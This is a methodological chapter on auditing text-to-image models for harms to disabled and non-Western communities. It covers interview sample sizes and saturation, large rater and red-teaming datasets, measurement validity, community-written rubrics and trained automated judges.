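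Lichtenberg and colleagues came closest to an automated measure, using a theory from social psychology that people judge groups by their warmth and competence. They subtracted the text embeddings of negative words such as "cold" from those of positive words such as "friendly" to get a direction for warmth, then scored each picture by how far its embedding pointed that way. They did the same for competence with words such as "smart" and "lazy". Pictures for "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" scored lowest on both, but usually scored higher when the prompt gave the person something to do.

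This is hard to reconcile with what participants said. In the original theory, people pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, and feel contempt for groups they see as neither warm nor competent. Taken literally, the scores indicate contempt. They may capture a harsher attitude than people admit to, as Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest, since some research on implicit associations finds the same pattern. Or CLIP may place wheelchairs near words like "cold" for reasons that have little to do with people's attitudes. No disabled people rated the pictures, so the scores can't be checked against their judgments.

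Nobody in these studies tried to count dignity, which may not be a single thing that a picture has or lacks. The Community Scorers project avoids this problem by training software on a community's own ratings. An auditor who prefers a count could start by asking disabled participants which pictures are undignified and why, as the wheelchair studies did. If they name the row of helpers at the door, two coders could look for helpers in 300 new pictures. This would show how often helpers appear, but it would measure lost dignity only if other disabled viewers objected to the same pictures.

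## How many people are enough, and how far the findings generalise

If one wheelchair user finds the row of helpers humiliating, the auditor has learned that such a picture can humiliate someone. A dozen interviews can't show whether most wheelchair users would agree.

One case is enough to show that a harm occurs, as long as there is a record of the prompt, the picture and the model version. In a submission to *Going PLACES*, a student in Ghana wanted a picture of a surgeon from the Ewe, one of the country's ethnic groups, and the model drew a white man operating on a sheep.

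How common a harm is depends on how often the model produces the offending pictures and how many members of the group would object to them. Researchers can estimate the first by generating new pictures and counting the offending ones, but for the second they need a random sample of the group, or something close to it. Small studies make a mistake when they treat a count of their own participants as an estimate for the whole group.

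### What 14 interviews can find

The 2024 study of Stable Diffusion had 14 interviewees. Suppose a share p of some group would raise a certain complaint if interviewed, and an auditor picks n members of the group at random. The formula for absences works for people as well as for pictures, so the chance of hearing the complaint at least once is:

P(at least one of n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of a group would raise a particular complaint, the probability that at least one of 14 randomly chosen members raises it is 1 − 0.9^14, or 77%. For a complaint that 5% would raise, the probability is 51%.

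| Share who would raise it | 6 people | 14 people | 30 people | 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 96% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 77% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 26% | 51% | 79% | 95% |
| 1% | 6% | 13% | 26% | 45% |

Fourteen interviews will therefore probably reveal widespread complaints but can easily miss rare ones. When none of the 14 interviewees mentions a problem, as many as 19% of the wider group might still have raised it if interviewed.

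Now suppose three of the 14 raise a complaint, which is 21%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the share in the whole group. With s as the share in the sample and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 14 people (21%), this gives 0.276 ± 0.200, or about 8% to 48%, so anywhere from a small minority to nearly half the group could share the complaint. (The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks would give an impossible lower end, slightly below zero.) For 30 of 140 people, also 21%, the range would be 15% to 29%.

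### Why purposive recruitment breaks these figures

Both calculations assume that the auditor draws people at random from one defined group and that their answers are independent. Participants recruited through the same network often think alike. If the 14 people were seven pairs of friends who always agreed, the chance of hearing the complaint shared by 10% of the group would fall from 77% to 52%.

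Recruiting people for their knowledge, known as purposive recruitment, reduces the number needed to find problems. Someone who has used a guide cane for 20 years is more likely to notice a badly drawn one than a blind person who has never used a cane. In the simulations in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017), choosing sources so that each added something new covered all the information with fewer sources than random sampling did. Purposive recruitment is therefore useful for finding complaints, but it is a poor way to estimate how many people share them because it favours people with something to say.

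The 14 interviewees came from 12 countries, and only one was from Bangladesh. The chance of hearing a complaint about pictures of Bangladesh that 10% of Bangladeshis would make was therefore 10%. It would have been 77% if all 14 had been Bangladeshi.

Even the "3" in "3 of 14" is doubtful, because people who don't mention something in an open interview may still consider it important (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006, *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*). If the auditor asked the other 11 directly, several might agree with the complaint.

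### Saturation

Qualitative researchers usually justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. To see how soon this happens, Guest and colleagues went back to 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria. The interviews were mainly about how women discuss sex and how honestly they report it to researchers. Guest and colleagues coded the transcripts in batches of six and recorded every new code.

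The first six interviews from Ghana produced 80 codes, and the next six added 20. The remaining 18 added only nine, so the first 12 interviews had yielded 92% of the codes for that country. Thirty interviews from Nigeria then added five codes, only one of them new in substance.

Widespread views appeared first. Twelve interviews had revealed all but one of the 36 codes that applied to the most participants, but had missed 18% of the codes in the least common third. This matters for an image audit because a member of a small Indigenous community may be the only person in a national sample who can see that her community is missing from the images.

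*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed later tests of this kind. Apart from a few outliers, studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, or 4 to 8 focus groups. However, 18 of the 22 datasets came from fairly uniform groups, such as patients with the same disease. A study in four countries needed 20 to 40 interviews to saturate the themes common to all four. In a study of HIV care, nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to fully understand what the codes meant.

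"Twelve interviews are enough" is a poor rule for an audit that covers many countries. Guest and colleagues suggest 12 people per group for comparing groups, which would mean 144 interviews for 12 countries. Fourteen interviews could still be enough for a question that concerns all the participants equally, such as how users feel when a model censors its own pictures.

An auditor can also decide when to stop while the interviews are under way. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule from Francis and colleagues, which is to analyse perhaps ten interviews and then continue until about three more in a row add nothing new. The rule is sensible for finding common complaints but can easily miss rare ones. If 10% of a group would raise a complaint, three randomly chosen members would all fail to mention it 73% of the time.

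In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke reject saturation for their own kind of thematic analysis. The concept implies that themes are already in the transcripts and that analysts can find them all. In their view, analysts create themes by interpreting what people say, so another reading can always produce a new one. They also suspect that some researchers invoke saturation as a "rhetorical device" to reassure readers about the sample size. A review of 83 qualitative studies, cited by Hennink and Kaiser, supports that suspicion, since none of the studies explained how it had reached saturation.

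The objection is strongest for interpretations. After a dozen interviews about pictures of teachers in Accra, an auditor may well have heard about every visible detail that bothers people, such as the tree and the missing classroom. But an analyst had to think of the idea that the pictures leave out the institutions people work in, and a thirteenth interview might lead the analyst to a better one.

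Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018) go further in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, arguing that every method of fixing the number of participants in advance rests on questionable assumptions. They are probably right, but funders and ethics committees still ask for a number. Researchers can reasonably give them a range, the reasons for it, and a rule for when to stop recruiting.

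### Information power and transferability

*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016) proposes replacing saturation with information power. The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants a study needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists the five factors that information power depends on. The examples in the table are invented.

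| Factor | Fewer people are enough | More people are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What is wrong with pictures of guide canes? | How does the model depict disability? |
| Sample | People who use a cane every day | People with any disability |
| Theory | An established account of harm guides the analysis | The auditor has no framework |
| Dialogue | An hour of detailed conversation | One-line answers |
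| Analysis | A close study of a few people's accounts | A comparison across many people |

By these criteria, the 2024 interviews had good dialogue, because people explained their choices as they made them, but their aim was broad and their sample was scattered. Information power doesn't give a required number of participants, so an auditor could use it to defend almost any sample. It is most useful before recruitment, when the auditor can still narrow an aim that is too broad for the budget.

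Qualitative researchers often rely on transferability to judge whether a finding applies elsewhere, which neither saturation nor information power shows. The researcher describes the participants, pictures and setting in enough detail for readers to judge whether the finding is likely to hold in a setting they know. For example, Indian participants in 2023 objected that a rich part of Mumbai looked like a village in the generated pictures. A reader in Kampala who knew the prompts and the model could reasonably have expected the same problem there, and Ugandan evaluators did report it in 2025.

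Such a judgement is still a prediction. It gives an auditor in Kampala a good reason to test for villages, but no estimate of how many images will show them.

### Are interviews just anecdotes?

Critics often say that qualitative samples are too small, and that 14 people's reactions are just anecdotes. The usual reply is that interviews aren't meant to measure prevalence. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise says that qualitative research doesn't set out to estimate figures for a population.

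The reply holds for claims that a harm exists and for claims about why people object. A good interview study is also less selective than a collection of anecdotes, which people retell because they are striking. The auditor asks everyone the same main questions, chooses the pictures by a stated rule and reports the participants who had no complaint.

But the reply fails when researchers write about what "users" or "Indians" think. That wording implies the view is common in the whole group, and researchers shouldn't imply this in the conclusion if they said in the methods section that they weren't measuring how common views are.

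Reaching saturation doesn't support such claims either, because it shows only that more people of the same kind would mostly repeat the same points. Twelve academics from Lahore might reach saturation quickly without raising anything that would bother a rickshaw driver. Hennink and Kaiser offer their results as evidence that small samples can be effective, which is fair if the aim is to cover the range of issues in a uniform group.

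The views of 14 people may be reason enough for a developer to change a model, because a harm doesn't have to offend a majority to matter. If a million people from a country use a model and 1% would find a certain picture degrading, that is 10,000 people. The developer can count how often the picture appears and weigh that against how bad the participants say it is.

### Many raters: the DIVE dataset

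Some researchers have recruited enough people to compare groups. For *Whose view of safety?*, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) built the DIVE dataset with 637 raters from the platform Prolific. The raters fell into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Each rater saw about 50 pictures with their prompts. They scored how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought others would find it. After excluding unreliable raters, the team had 31,980 responses on 1,000 pictures.

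The differences between broad groups were statistically clear but small. On personal harm, a Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher score than a white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The probability was 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The first two probabilities fell to 53% and 52% when people judged what others would find harmful, so an interviewer who asks only about other people's reactions may miss part of the difference between groups.

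Some combinations of traits mattered more than single traits. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for all raters of that age was 1.04. Most of the other combinations of two traits showed no clear effect after the team corrected for running many tests.

The team also simulated ordinary safety reviews, in which about five people judge each picture. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latin American or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that a panel of everyone else would pass. A company could easily miss these pictures if it never checked who its raters were.

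DIVE raters also flagged many biased pictures that specialists trained in safety policy had passed, but the way the pictures were chosen put the specialists at a disadvantage. The pictures came from Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge in which people submitted pictures they considered unsafe and five specialists checked each one. The DIVE team favoured pictures that had caused disagreement. All five specialists had agreed that 44% of the pictures in the original collection were unsafe, but only 5.5% of those in DIVE. This selection removed most of the cases the specialists had caught, and it also means that DIVE can't be used to estimate how common harmful pictures are.

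The raters didn't necessarily belong to the groups depicted. All of them lived in the United States or Britain and spoke fluent English, and someone of Indian descent in Leeds might have rated a picture of Mexican men. The categories were also crude, since the "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians and the "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East. Each picture had only about one rater from each of the 30 groups, so the data can support averages over many pictures but can't show what young Black women think of a particular picture.

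### Many searchers: "Going PLACES"

The team behind *Going PLACES* (May 2026) wanted to find as many kinds of failure as possible. Their method was red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Students at four universities submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a picture they considered harmful:

| Region | Submissions | Students counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 6,565 | 81 |
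| Nigeria | 5,152 | 183 |
| Karnataka, India | 7,536 | 140 |
| Punjab, India | 6,886 | 120 |

The total of 524 students may be too low, because 58% of the records from Karnataka lack an identifier.

Stereotypes and bias were the most common type of harm, and sexually explicit pictures were relatively rare. Submissions from India were more often about religion, and those from Ghana and Nigeria about race or ethnicity. The Nigerian students also reported more hate and harassment than the others.

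Students' comments revealed harms that the submission form had no category for. The researchers call one group normative dissonance, in which a picture breaks a local religious rule, law or custom, or shows a bad omen. In Ghana, for example, a student objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon. Other comments described erasure, as when the Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a *veena*, a traditional string instrument. Students also reported demeaning pictures of poor, dirty surroundings, sometimes even when the prompt had described someone well off.

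An automated safety classifier passed 55.5% of the submitted pictures. It checked only for violent, sexual and dangerous content, so most of these cultural harms fell outside its categories.

The researchers present the small overlap with Adversarial Nibbler (83 prompts) as a sign that their collection is new. This is weak evidence, since two people typing freely will rarely write the same sentence. Prompts with a culturally specific term were more common in the older collection (74%) than in the new one (58%). However, the new prompts covered a more varied set of subjects, including food, rituals, places and social life, which is better evidence of breadth.

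There were also fewer viewpoints than submissions. One person contributed a large part of Adversarial Nibbler, and a few hundred students in four places made the 26,139 submissions to the newer project.

Working at this scale also meant the researchers got less detail about each submission. Only 15.3% of submissions had a written comment, and in Nigeria only 0.3% did, or roughly 15 comments. The researchers left Nigeria out of their analysis of comments, so they can't explain why students there reported more hate and harassment. In many of the cases involving religious rules, the student had asked for the forbidden act, so those pictures show only what the model will draw on request.

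| | 2024 interviews | *Whose view of safety?* | *Going PLACES* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 637 | At least 524 |
| Pictures | Sets of 50 from each participant's chosen prompts | 1,000 that the researchers selected | Whatever the students found |
| Reasons | Participants explained their choices aloud | 5,372 optional comments | Comments on 15.3% of submissions |
| Best used for | Why a picture hurts | How groups differ on average | What kinds of failure exist |

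### Where a finding stops applying

A finding from one group of people may not hold for another. At a workshop for *Going PLACES*, some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because of a local association between cats and witchcraft. Most viewers in Britain would just see a cat. Adding more Nigerian participants would show how widespread the association is in Nigeria, but not how people in Britain would react to the picture.

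Changing one word of the prompt can undo a finding. In the large disability test, wheelchairs dominated the pictures for "disabled" but not those for "impaired". An auditor should therefore test several wordings before saying that a model depicts a group in a certain way.

Results in one language may not carry over to another, or to another country's version of the same language. In Ghana, a "boneshaker" is a well-known type of local truck, but when asked for one, a model drew a bed. An audit with American English prompts would have missed this error. Comparing languages is difficult because the speakers differ too. Hausa and Yoruba prompts in *Going PLACES* were more often about hate and harassment than Kannada ones, but different students wrote them, so the language may not be the cause.

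Findings can change between versions of a model. Human raters judged Midjourney's faces more attractive than those in real photographs, and this gap was wider for version 8 than for version 6, so applying the version 6 figure to version 8 would underestimate the bias. *Going PLACES* appeared in 2026 but used older models such as Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its findings may not hold for newer ones.

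Results can depend on when an audit is done, even when the model's name stays the same. In the eight-country study of Gemini, pictures generated within a short period were unusually alike, so one afternoon's results may not represent a month of use. Viewers' interpretations also change over time. The Chinese interviewee in 2024 connected the face masks in her pictures with Covid, which nobody could have done in early 2019. An auditor who repeats a study years later should therefore show the new participants some of the old pictures alongside the new ones, because any change in reactions to the old pictures can't be due to the model.

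## Turning participants' judgements into repeatable measurements

Interviews and workshops take weeks to arrange, and a developer may replace the model before the researchers publish. Bringing the same people back for every new version is rarely practical. Two projects have therefore tried to record participants' standards in a form that software can apply. One wrote rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging an image, and the other trained a multimodal judge on community ratings. Researchers at Microsoft led both projects and developed the framework behind them, so this research comes largely from one company.

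### From a concept to a number

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes evaluation as filling in the four blanks in "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". An auditor could measure how often (amount) disabled people appear without dignity (concept) in 300 pictures (instances) out of all those a model might generate for a prompt (population). The concept is the hardest blank to fill, because two people who both want dignified pictures can disagree about whether a particular one is dignified.

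Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science to divide the work into stages. The example in the table is the picture of colleagues helping a wheelchair user through a door she could open herself.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What participants can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | People attach many meanings to a word | "Dignity" | Say what it means to them |
| Systematisation | The auditor narrows these meanings to an explicit definition with visible signs | Others do something for the person that she could do herself | Propose signs and object to others |
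| Operationalisation | The auditor builds an instrument that produces scores | Instructions for two coders, with borderline examples | Test the instructions or do the coding |
| Application | The auditor uses the instrument on a sample | 300 new pictures from one model | Suggest prompts |
| Interrogation | The auditor checks the definition, the instrument and the scores | Other disabled people look at the scored pictures | Point out wrong scores |

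Machine learning researchers often skip systematisation. Wallach and colleagues give the example of two popular tests for stereotypes in language models. The crowdworkers who helped build them had only a broad definition, so each had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Nobody can tell from the final score which answer it reflects.

Systematisation is the easiest stage for people without technical training to influence. In another example from Wallach and colleagues, a team measuring demeaning text lists phrases to look for, and disabled people point out that the list should include calling someone "inspirational". They would struggle to make this objection if they were shown only a finished classifier.

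Checking an instrument that measures dignity is difficult because there are no correct scores to compare its results with. Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence. The definition should look reasonable (face validity) and cover what matters about the concept (content validity). Scores should resemble those from a trusted measure of the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other things, such as image quality (discriminant validity). They should also fit what people already know about the concept (hypothesis validity) and predict related outcomes (predictive validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. An instrument that passes these checks in one setting needs to be checked again in another.

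### Testing a definition before using it

In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tested Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure in text before anyone had built a measurement instrument from it. The definition comes with a list of 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists or treating two groups as the same. In six two-hour workshops in New York, 23 people described erasure in their own words and sorted example sentences before seeing the definition.

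Participants mostly agreed with the 12 patterns, but their agreement is weaker support because they came up with examples for only half of them and accepted the rest after the researchers showed them the list. The researchers noticed that people who see a finished definition tend to say it looks fine, and they advise facilitators to ask explicitly what is missing.

The disagreements were more useful. Participants thought an event "limited to women only" excluded people without erasing anyone. They judged it differently when the announcement also told trans women to make their own spaces, because this denied that trans women are women. The list included exclusion but didn't distinguish between these two cases, so two coders could have scored the same sentence differently.

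Participants also found that the definition, which applied to single statements, could miss harm that appears only across many outputs. This gap matters for images too. In one scenario, a system kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples. No single story was a problem, but one participant said it would be erasure if the system made the same assumption "even after prompting 100 times".

A few participants thought that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" erase people by dismissing their views. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these labels refer to opinions, not marginalised groups, so researchers still have to decide which objections should change a definition. The participants were also a narrow group, mostly aged 25 to 34 and politically liberal. The study didn't produce a measurement instrument, so it can't show that consulting people leads to better scores.

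### A rubric for a guide cane

Johnson and colleagues went on to build instruments with 27 participants from their three communities in Britain, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They picked two objects for each community and wrote a rubric for each one from what participants said in the workshops.

One of the objects was the guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. Participants judged pictures of canes mainly by whether a blind person could use the cane and whether anyone might mistake it for something that sighted people use. The researchers turned these two standards into seven criteria, then applied them to 50 new pictures, ten from each of five models.

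| Criterion | Reason | Pictures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| The cane isn't deformed | Usable | 82% |
| The handle isn't curved | Usable | 58% |
| It is a long stick, about five feet | Usable | 68% |
| Part of the body is white | Usable | 100% |
| There is a tip at the bottom | Usable | 94% |
| It isn't a wooden walking stick | Not mistaken for something else | 100% |
| It has no candy-cane stripes | Not mistaken for something else | 80% |
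| All seven | | 40% |

A picture had to meet every criterion to count as acceptable. The most common fault was a curved handle, which makes the cane look like a walking stick.

The rubric contains knowledge that the language model GPT-4o lacked. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubric for the cane, it included a red band near the bottom. Participants had explained that red tape often shows that the user is both deaf and blind, so most canes shouldn't need it. GPT-4o's rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing notes by touch, required a screen for visual feedback. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree was much closer to the community's, although it allowed silk and participants insisted on cotton. An auditor with little money could therefore start with a generated rubric and ask a few people from the community to correct it. Many corrections would be a reason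 to hold proper workshops.

How blind participants learned about the pictures may have influenced the criteria. They relied on written descriptions, and most worked with a sighted partner. The descriptions followed a template written by a blind member of the team and gave the shape, material and colour of every cane. Most of the criteria concern these three features, perhaps because participants care most about them or because they had less chance to object to anything else.

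Across the six objects, the share of acceptable pictures ranged from none for the *Chundan Vallam*, a racing boat from Kerala, to 40% for the guide cane. Results also differed widely between models. Of the 300 pictures, 44 were acceptable, and 29 of those came from GPT-Image-1, the newest model tested. Flux.1 Dev produced none. GPT-Image-1 got nine out of ten canes right with just the prompt "A photo of a guide cane", while Flux got none right with a detailed description. With only ten pictures, GPT-Image-1's true rate could be between about 60% and 98%, but it clearly did better than Flux.

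Pass rates aren't comparable between objects because the rubrics differ in length and strictness. The saree has five criteria and the boat has ten. If a picture had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would have a 59% chance of passing the saree rubric and a 35% chance of passing the boat rubric. One strict criterion can also decide the result. For the *pallanguzhi*, a board game from Tamil Nadu, only 18% of the pictures showed the right playing pieces (cowrie shells or tamarind seeds), and exactly 18% met the whole rubric. Every picture that failed therefore lacked the right pieces, though it may have had other faults too.

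The researchers also compared the rubrics with workshop participants' judgements of whether each of 84 pictures could represent the object. Participants disagreed on 33% of the pictures. The rubrics matched the majority judgement for more than 80% of them, but a close match was likely because the researchers had written the rubrics from the same discussions. The result shows that seven or so criteria can summarise what people said, but it doesn't show whether the criteria would predict their opinion of new pictures. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that new pictures and new judgements would have been a better test.

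### When most pictures fail

A person applied the rubrics to the 300 new pictures, which is too slow for regular use. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o to apply the same rubrics to the same pictures, and compared its results with those of one researcher per rubric, who had run the workshops. The two sets of results matched for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object.

High agreement can be misleading when most pictures are unacceptable. A judge that rejected every picture would still agree with the researcher on 90% of the pictures of the drum in the table, because only 10% of them were acceptable.

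| Object | Acceptable pictures | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement if a judge rejects everything | Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| *Mridangam* (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| *Pallanguzhi* (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| *Chundan Vallam* (boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% | 0 |

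The baseline that ignores the image does as well as GPT-4o for the saree and better for four other objects. By Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, GPT-4o did reasonably well on canes and sarees, but its verdicts on the board game and the boat were close to worthless. The kappa values are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

GPT-4o's mistakes would also mislead a developer. It accepted 17% of the boats, and all of those were wrong. It accepted about 20% of the braille notetakers, but only about a quarter of those were right.

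When most pictures pass, the opposite problem arises, and a judge can score well by accepting everything. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher about deformity for 84% of the canes, but a judge that never reported a deformity would have scored 82%. GPT-4o detected only 11% of the deformed canes. It was much better at detecting candy-cane stripes (84%) and curved handles (72%). As image models improve, more pictures will pass and this problem will matter more. Auditors should report how many of the bad pictures a judge caught and how many of the good ones it accepted, because overall agreement shows neither.

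GPT-4o had particular trouble judging shape and arrangement. It agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time on whether the braille dots formed valid cells, even though no one could read the braille without them. Some criteria, such as whether a board is teakwood, may be impossible to check from a picture. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so a newer model would probably agree with the researcher more often.

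Human coders also had difficulties, partly because of the rubric's wording. A second researcher, who hadn't taken part in the workshops, agreed with the workshop researcher on only 64% of the canes, fewer than GPT-4o did. The rubric required white "sections", which the second researcher took to mean at least two. The rule against "heavy" embellishment on a saree was also unclear. The workshop researcher remembered that participants accepted decoration on the gold border, but the rubric didn't mention this. Example pictures for each criterion would help both people and software.

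### Four hundred photographs

A rubric works best for an object whose parts people can list, and is harder to write for a good picture of a blind student in class. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) asked organisations to show what they wanted instead of describing it. Three took part: one for people with visual impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. Each appointed a project lead, who worked three days a week for three months.

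The leads began by choosing about ten photographs and explaining why each was a good picture of their community. They then arranged their main themes as the pages of an imaginary magazine, which made them think about how outsiders would see the pictures. After consulting community members, each lead assembled a Community Library of about 400 real photographs, sorted by theme. For each photograph they wrote why it belonged there and marked the people and objects that mattered.

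The libraries differ in ways that a single standard for all disabled people would miss. All three organisations wanted pictures of people at work, but the American lead chose ordinary jobs, the lead for people of short stature in Kenya emphasised politicians and other leaders, and the lead for people with visual impairments included a blind DJ and a photographer. Education was central for both Kenyan organisations, while the American one emphasised family and celebration more.

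Consultation changed some of the choices. Sixteen people with visual impairments attended a workshop in Nairobi, and some feared that rural scenes would reinforce stereotypes. None of them lived in the countryside. When the lead later visited rural areas, he met many blind farmers and added farming as a theme. "We assumed visually impaired people didn't farm," he said. Without that trip, the library would have left out blind farmers, and any software trained to follow it might have given pictures of them lower scores.

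The American organisation has more than 7,500 members, but its lead consulted only board members and committee chairs, and their comments led to little change. The lead for people of short stature in Kenya consulted 57 members in interviews and group sessions.

### Training a judge on one person's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes how researchers used these libraries to train an automated judge, called a Community Scorer, for each community. They gave 100 prompts based on the photographs to each of three image models, which made about 300 pictures per community. The project lead rated every picture from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers then trained Phi-4, a small multimodal model, to predict these ratings.

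The leads gave one overall rating because separate scores hadn't worked in early trials. For instance, they couldn't rate representation consistently when the picture quality was poor. Choosing the better of two pictures was hard too, because one might make a disabled person look like a child while the other left out the disability. An overall rating also lets the leads weigh a mistake against everything else in the picture. The lead for people with visual impairments would rate a respectful picture of an inclusive Kenyan classroom highly even if the braille device was slightly wrong. Under the British rubric for a braille notetaker, however, any picture with invalid braille fails, no matter how good the scene is.

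Leads also noticed problems that a checklist might overlook. For example, software that checked only for a stool would have passed a picture of a student of short stature on a stepping stool. One lead marked it down, partly because the student looked like a child. The stool was also unsafe, since the ones people really use fold up and have a second step.

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 new pictures. The researchers then compared how each scorer and each lead ranked the pictures, using Kendall's tau. For every pair of pictures, the measure records whether both put the same one higher. If C is the number of pairs on which they agree and D the number on which they disagree, then, leaving out ties:

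τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose the lead ranks four pictures A, B, C, D and the scorer ranks them A, C, B, D. The two rankings put five of the six pairs in the same order and differ only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Method | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
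|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| CAIRE, a metric of cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore, a multimodal judge of prompt match | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore, which compares the embeddings of picture and prompt, was nearly useless for this purpose. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.02 corresponds to agreement with the lead on 51% of pairs, and 0.13 to agreement on 57%. The Community Scorers did better, agreeing on 61% to 75%, but at the lower figure the scorer still misordered about two pairs in five.

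Training clearly helped, because each scorer did significantly better than Phi-4 had before training. The scorers' advantage over LLaVAScore, the best ready-made metric overall, is less certain. The p-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, and none met the threshold of about 0.017 (0.05 / 3) that the researchers used to correct for running three tests. All three differences favoured the Community Scorer, so it is probably better on average, but the study is too small to confirm this for any one community. For people with visual impairments, CAIRE came closer than LLaVAScore to the scorer's performance. The comparison didn't include the largest multimodal models, so a strong current model with a good description of the community might do as well without this training.

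A lead's own consistency limits how well any scorer can do. The lead for people with visual impairments rated some pictures again six months later, and his two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Weighted kappa measures agreement, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The scorer reached 0.24 against his ratings, so it could improve, but not all the way to 1. Some of his changes corrected oversights, such as missing a blindfold on a blind person. The scorer had learned from the first ratings, including their mistakes.

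The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. Phi-4 without training let through 95% to 100% of the pictures, good or bad. The Community Scorers let through only 20% to 50% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69% to 90% of those rated 4 or 5. If a model made 50 good pictures and 50 bad ones, a Community Scorer would keep 35 to 45 of the good ones and 10 to 25 of the bad ones. That would be a noticeable improvement for users, though they would lose some good pictures.

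This result applies to pictures that had already passed a human check. To spare the leads, the researchers removed sexual or violent pictures and malformed bodies. They also tried to remove demeaning caricatures, such as a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf, and pictures that left out the disability entirely. A product would have no such check. A scorer might easily reject a picture like the elf, but nobody has tested this, and the researchers warn against using the scorers to detect extreme harms.

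The Community Scorers project describes the filtering test as evidence of consequential validity. In Wallach and colleagues' framework, that term also covers wider effects on society, which this test didn't examine. For example, a filter that judges one picture at a time could keep 20 respectful pictures of blind people that all show young women with white canes. Each picture would deserve its score, but the set would include no men or older people. The project acknowledges that it doesn't measure diversity, so an auditor would have to count who remains after filtering.

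The ratings also come from one person per community. The researchers justify this with Coyne's authority model, in which a rater has the right to decide for a group, and with the months of consultation. This justification is stronger for the Kenyan leads, who consulted ordinary members, than for the American lead. Yet the American scorer had the highest tau. A high tau shows that the software can predict the lead's ratings, but not that other members would give the same ones. A simple test would be to have 20 other members rate the same pictures.

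Fewer than 300 ratings may not be enough, since the researchers found the scorer unreliable for the one community that supplied fewer. The ratings also cover only the mistakes of three image models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may make different ones. Before using a scorer on a new model, an auditor should have the community rate a sample of that model's images.

### What a score leaves out

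The main objection to both instruments is that they reduce a contested meaning to one number. Qadri and colleagues argue for "thick evaluations" on the grounds that a picture's meaning depends on who is looking, and a score can represent only one viewer's judgement or an average. Johnson and colleagues left the most contested features out of their rubrics and admit that this could reproduce the dominant view in a community.

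This could happen with red tape on canes. Participants disagreed about the tape, so the rubric doesn't mention it. But coders disagreed about when a cane's pattern was too decorative, and a strict coder might fail a red-banded cane under the rule against stripes. The coder would then be rejecting a kind of cane that deafblind people use, and readers couldn't tell this from the final percentage.

A score can also fail to record mixed feelings. The American project lead described how strangers stare at people with dwarfism. She hoped for a future without this, but said she would still feel "validated" if some generated pictures showed it, because being stared at is part of her community's history. If one member found such a picture humiliating and another found it honest, they might rate it 2 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the average of 3.5 would describe neither reaction.

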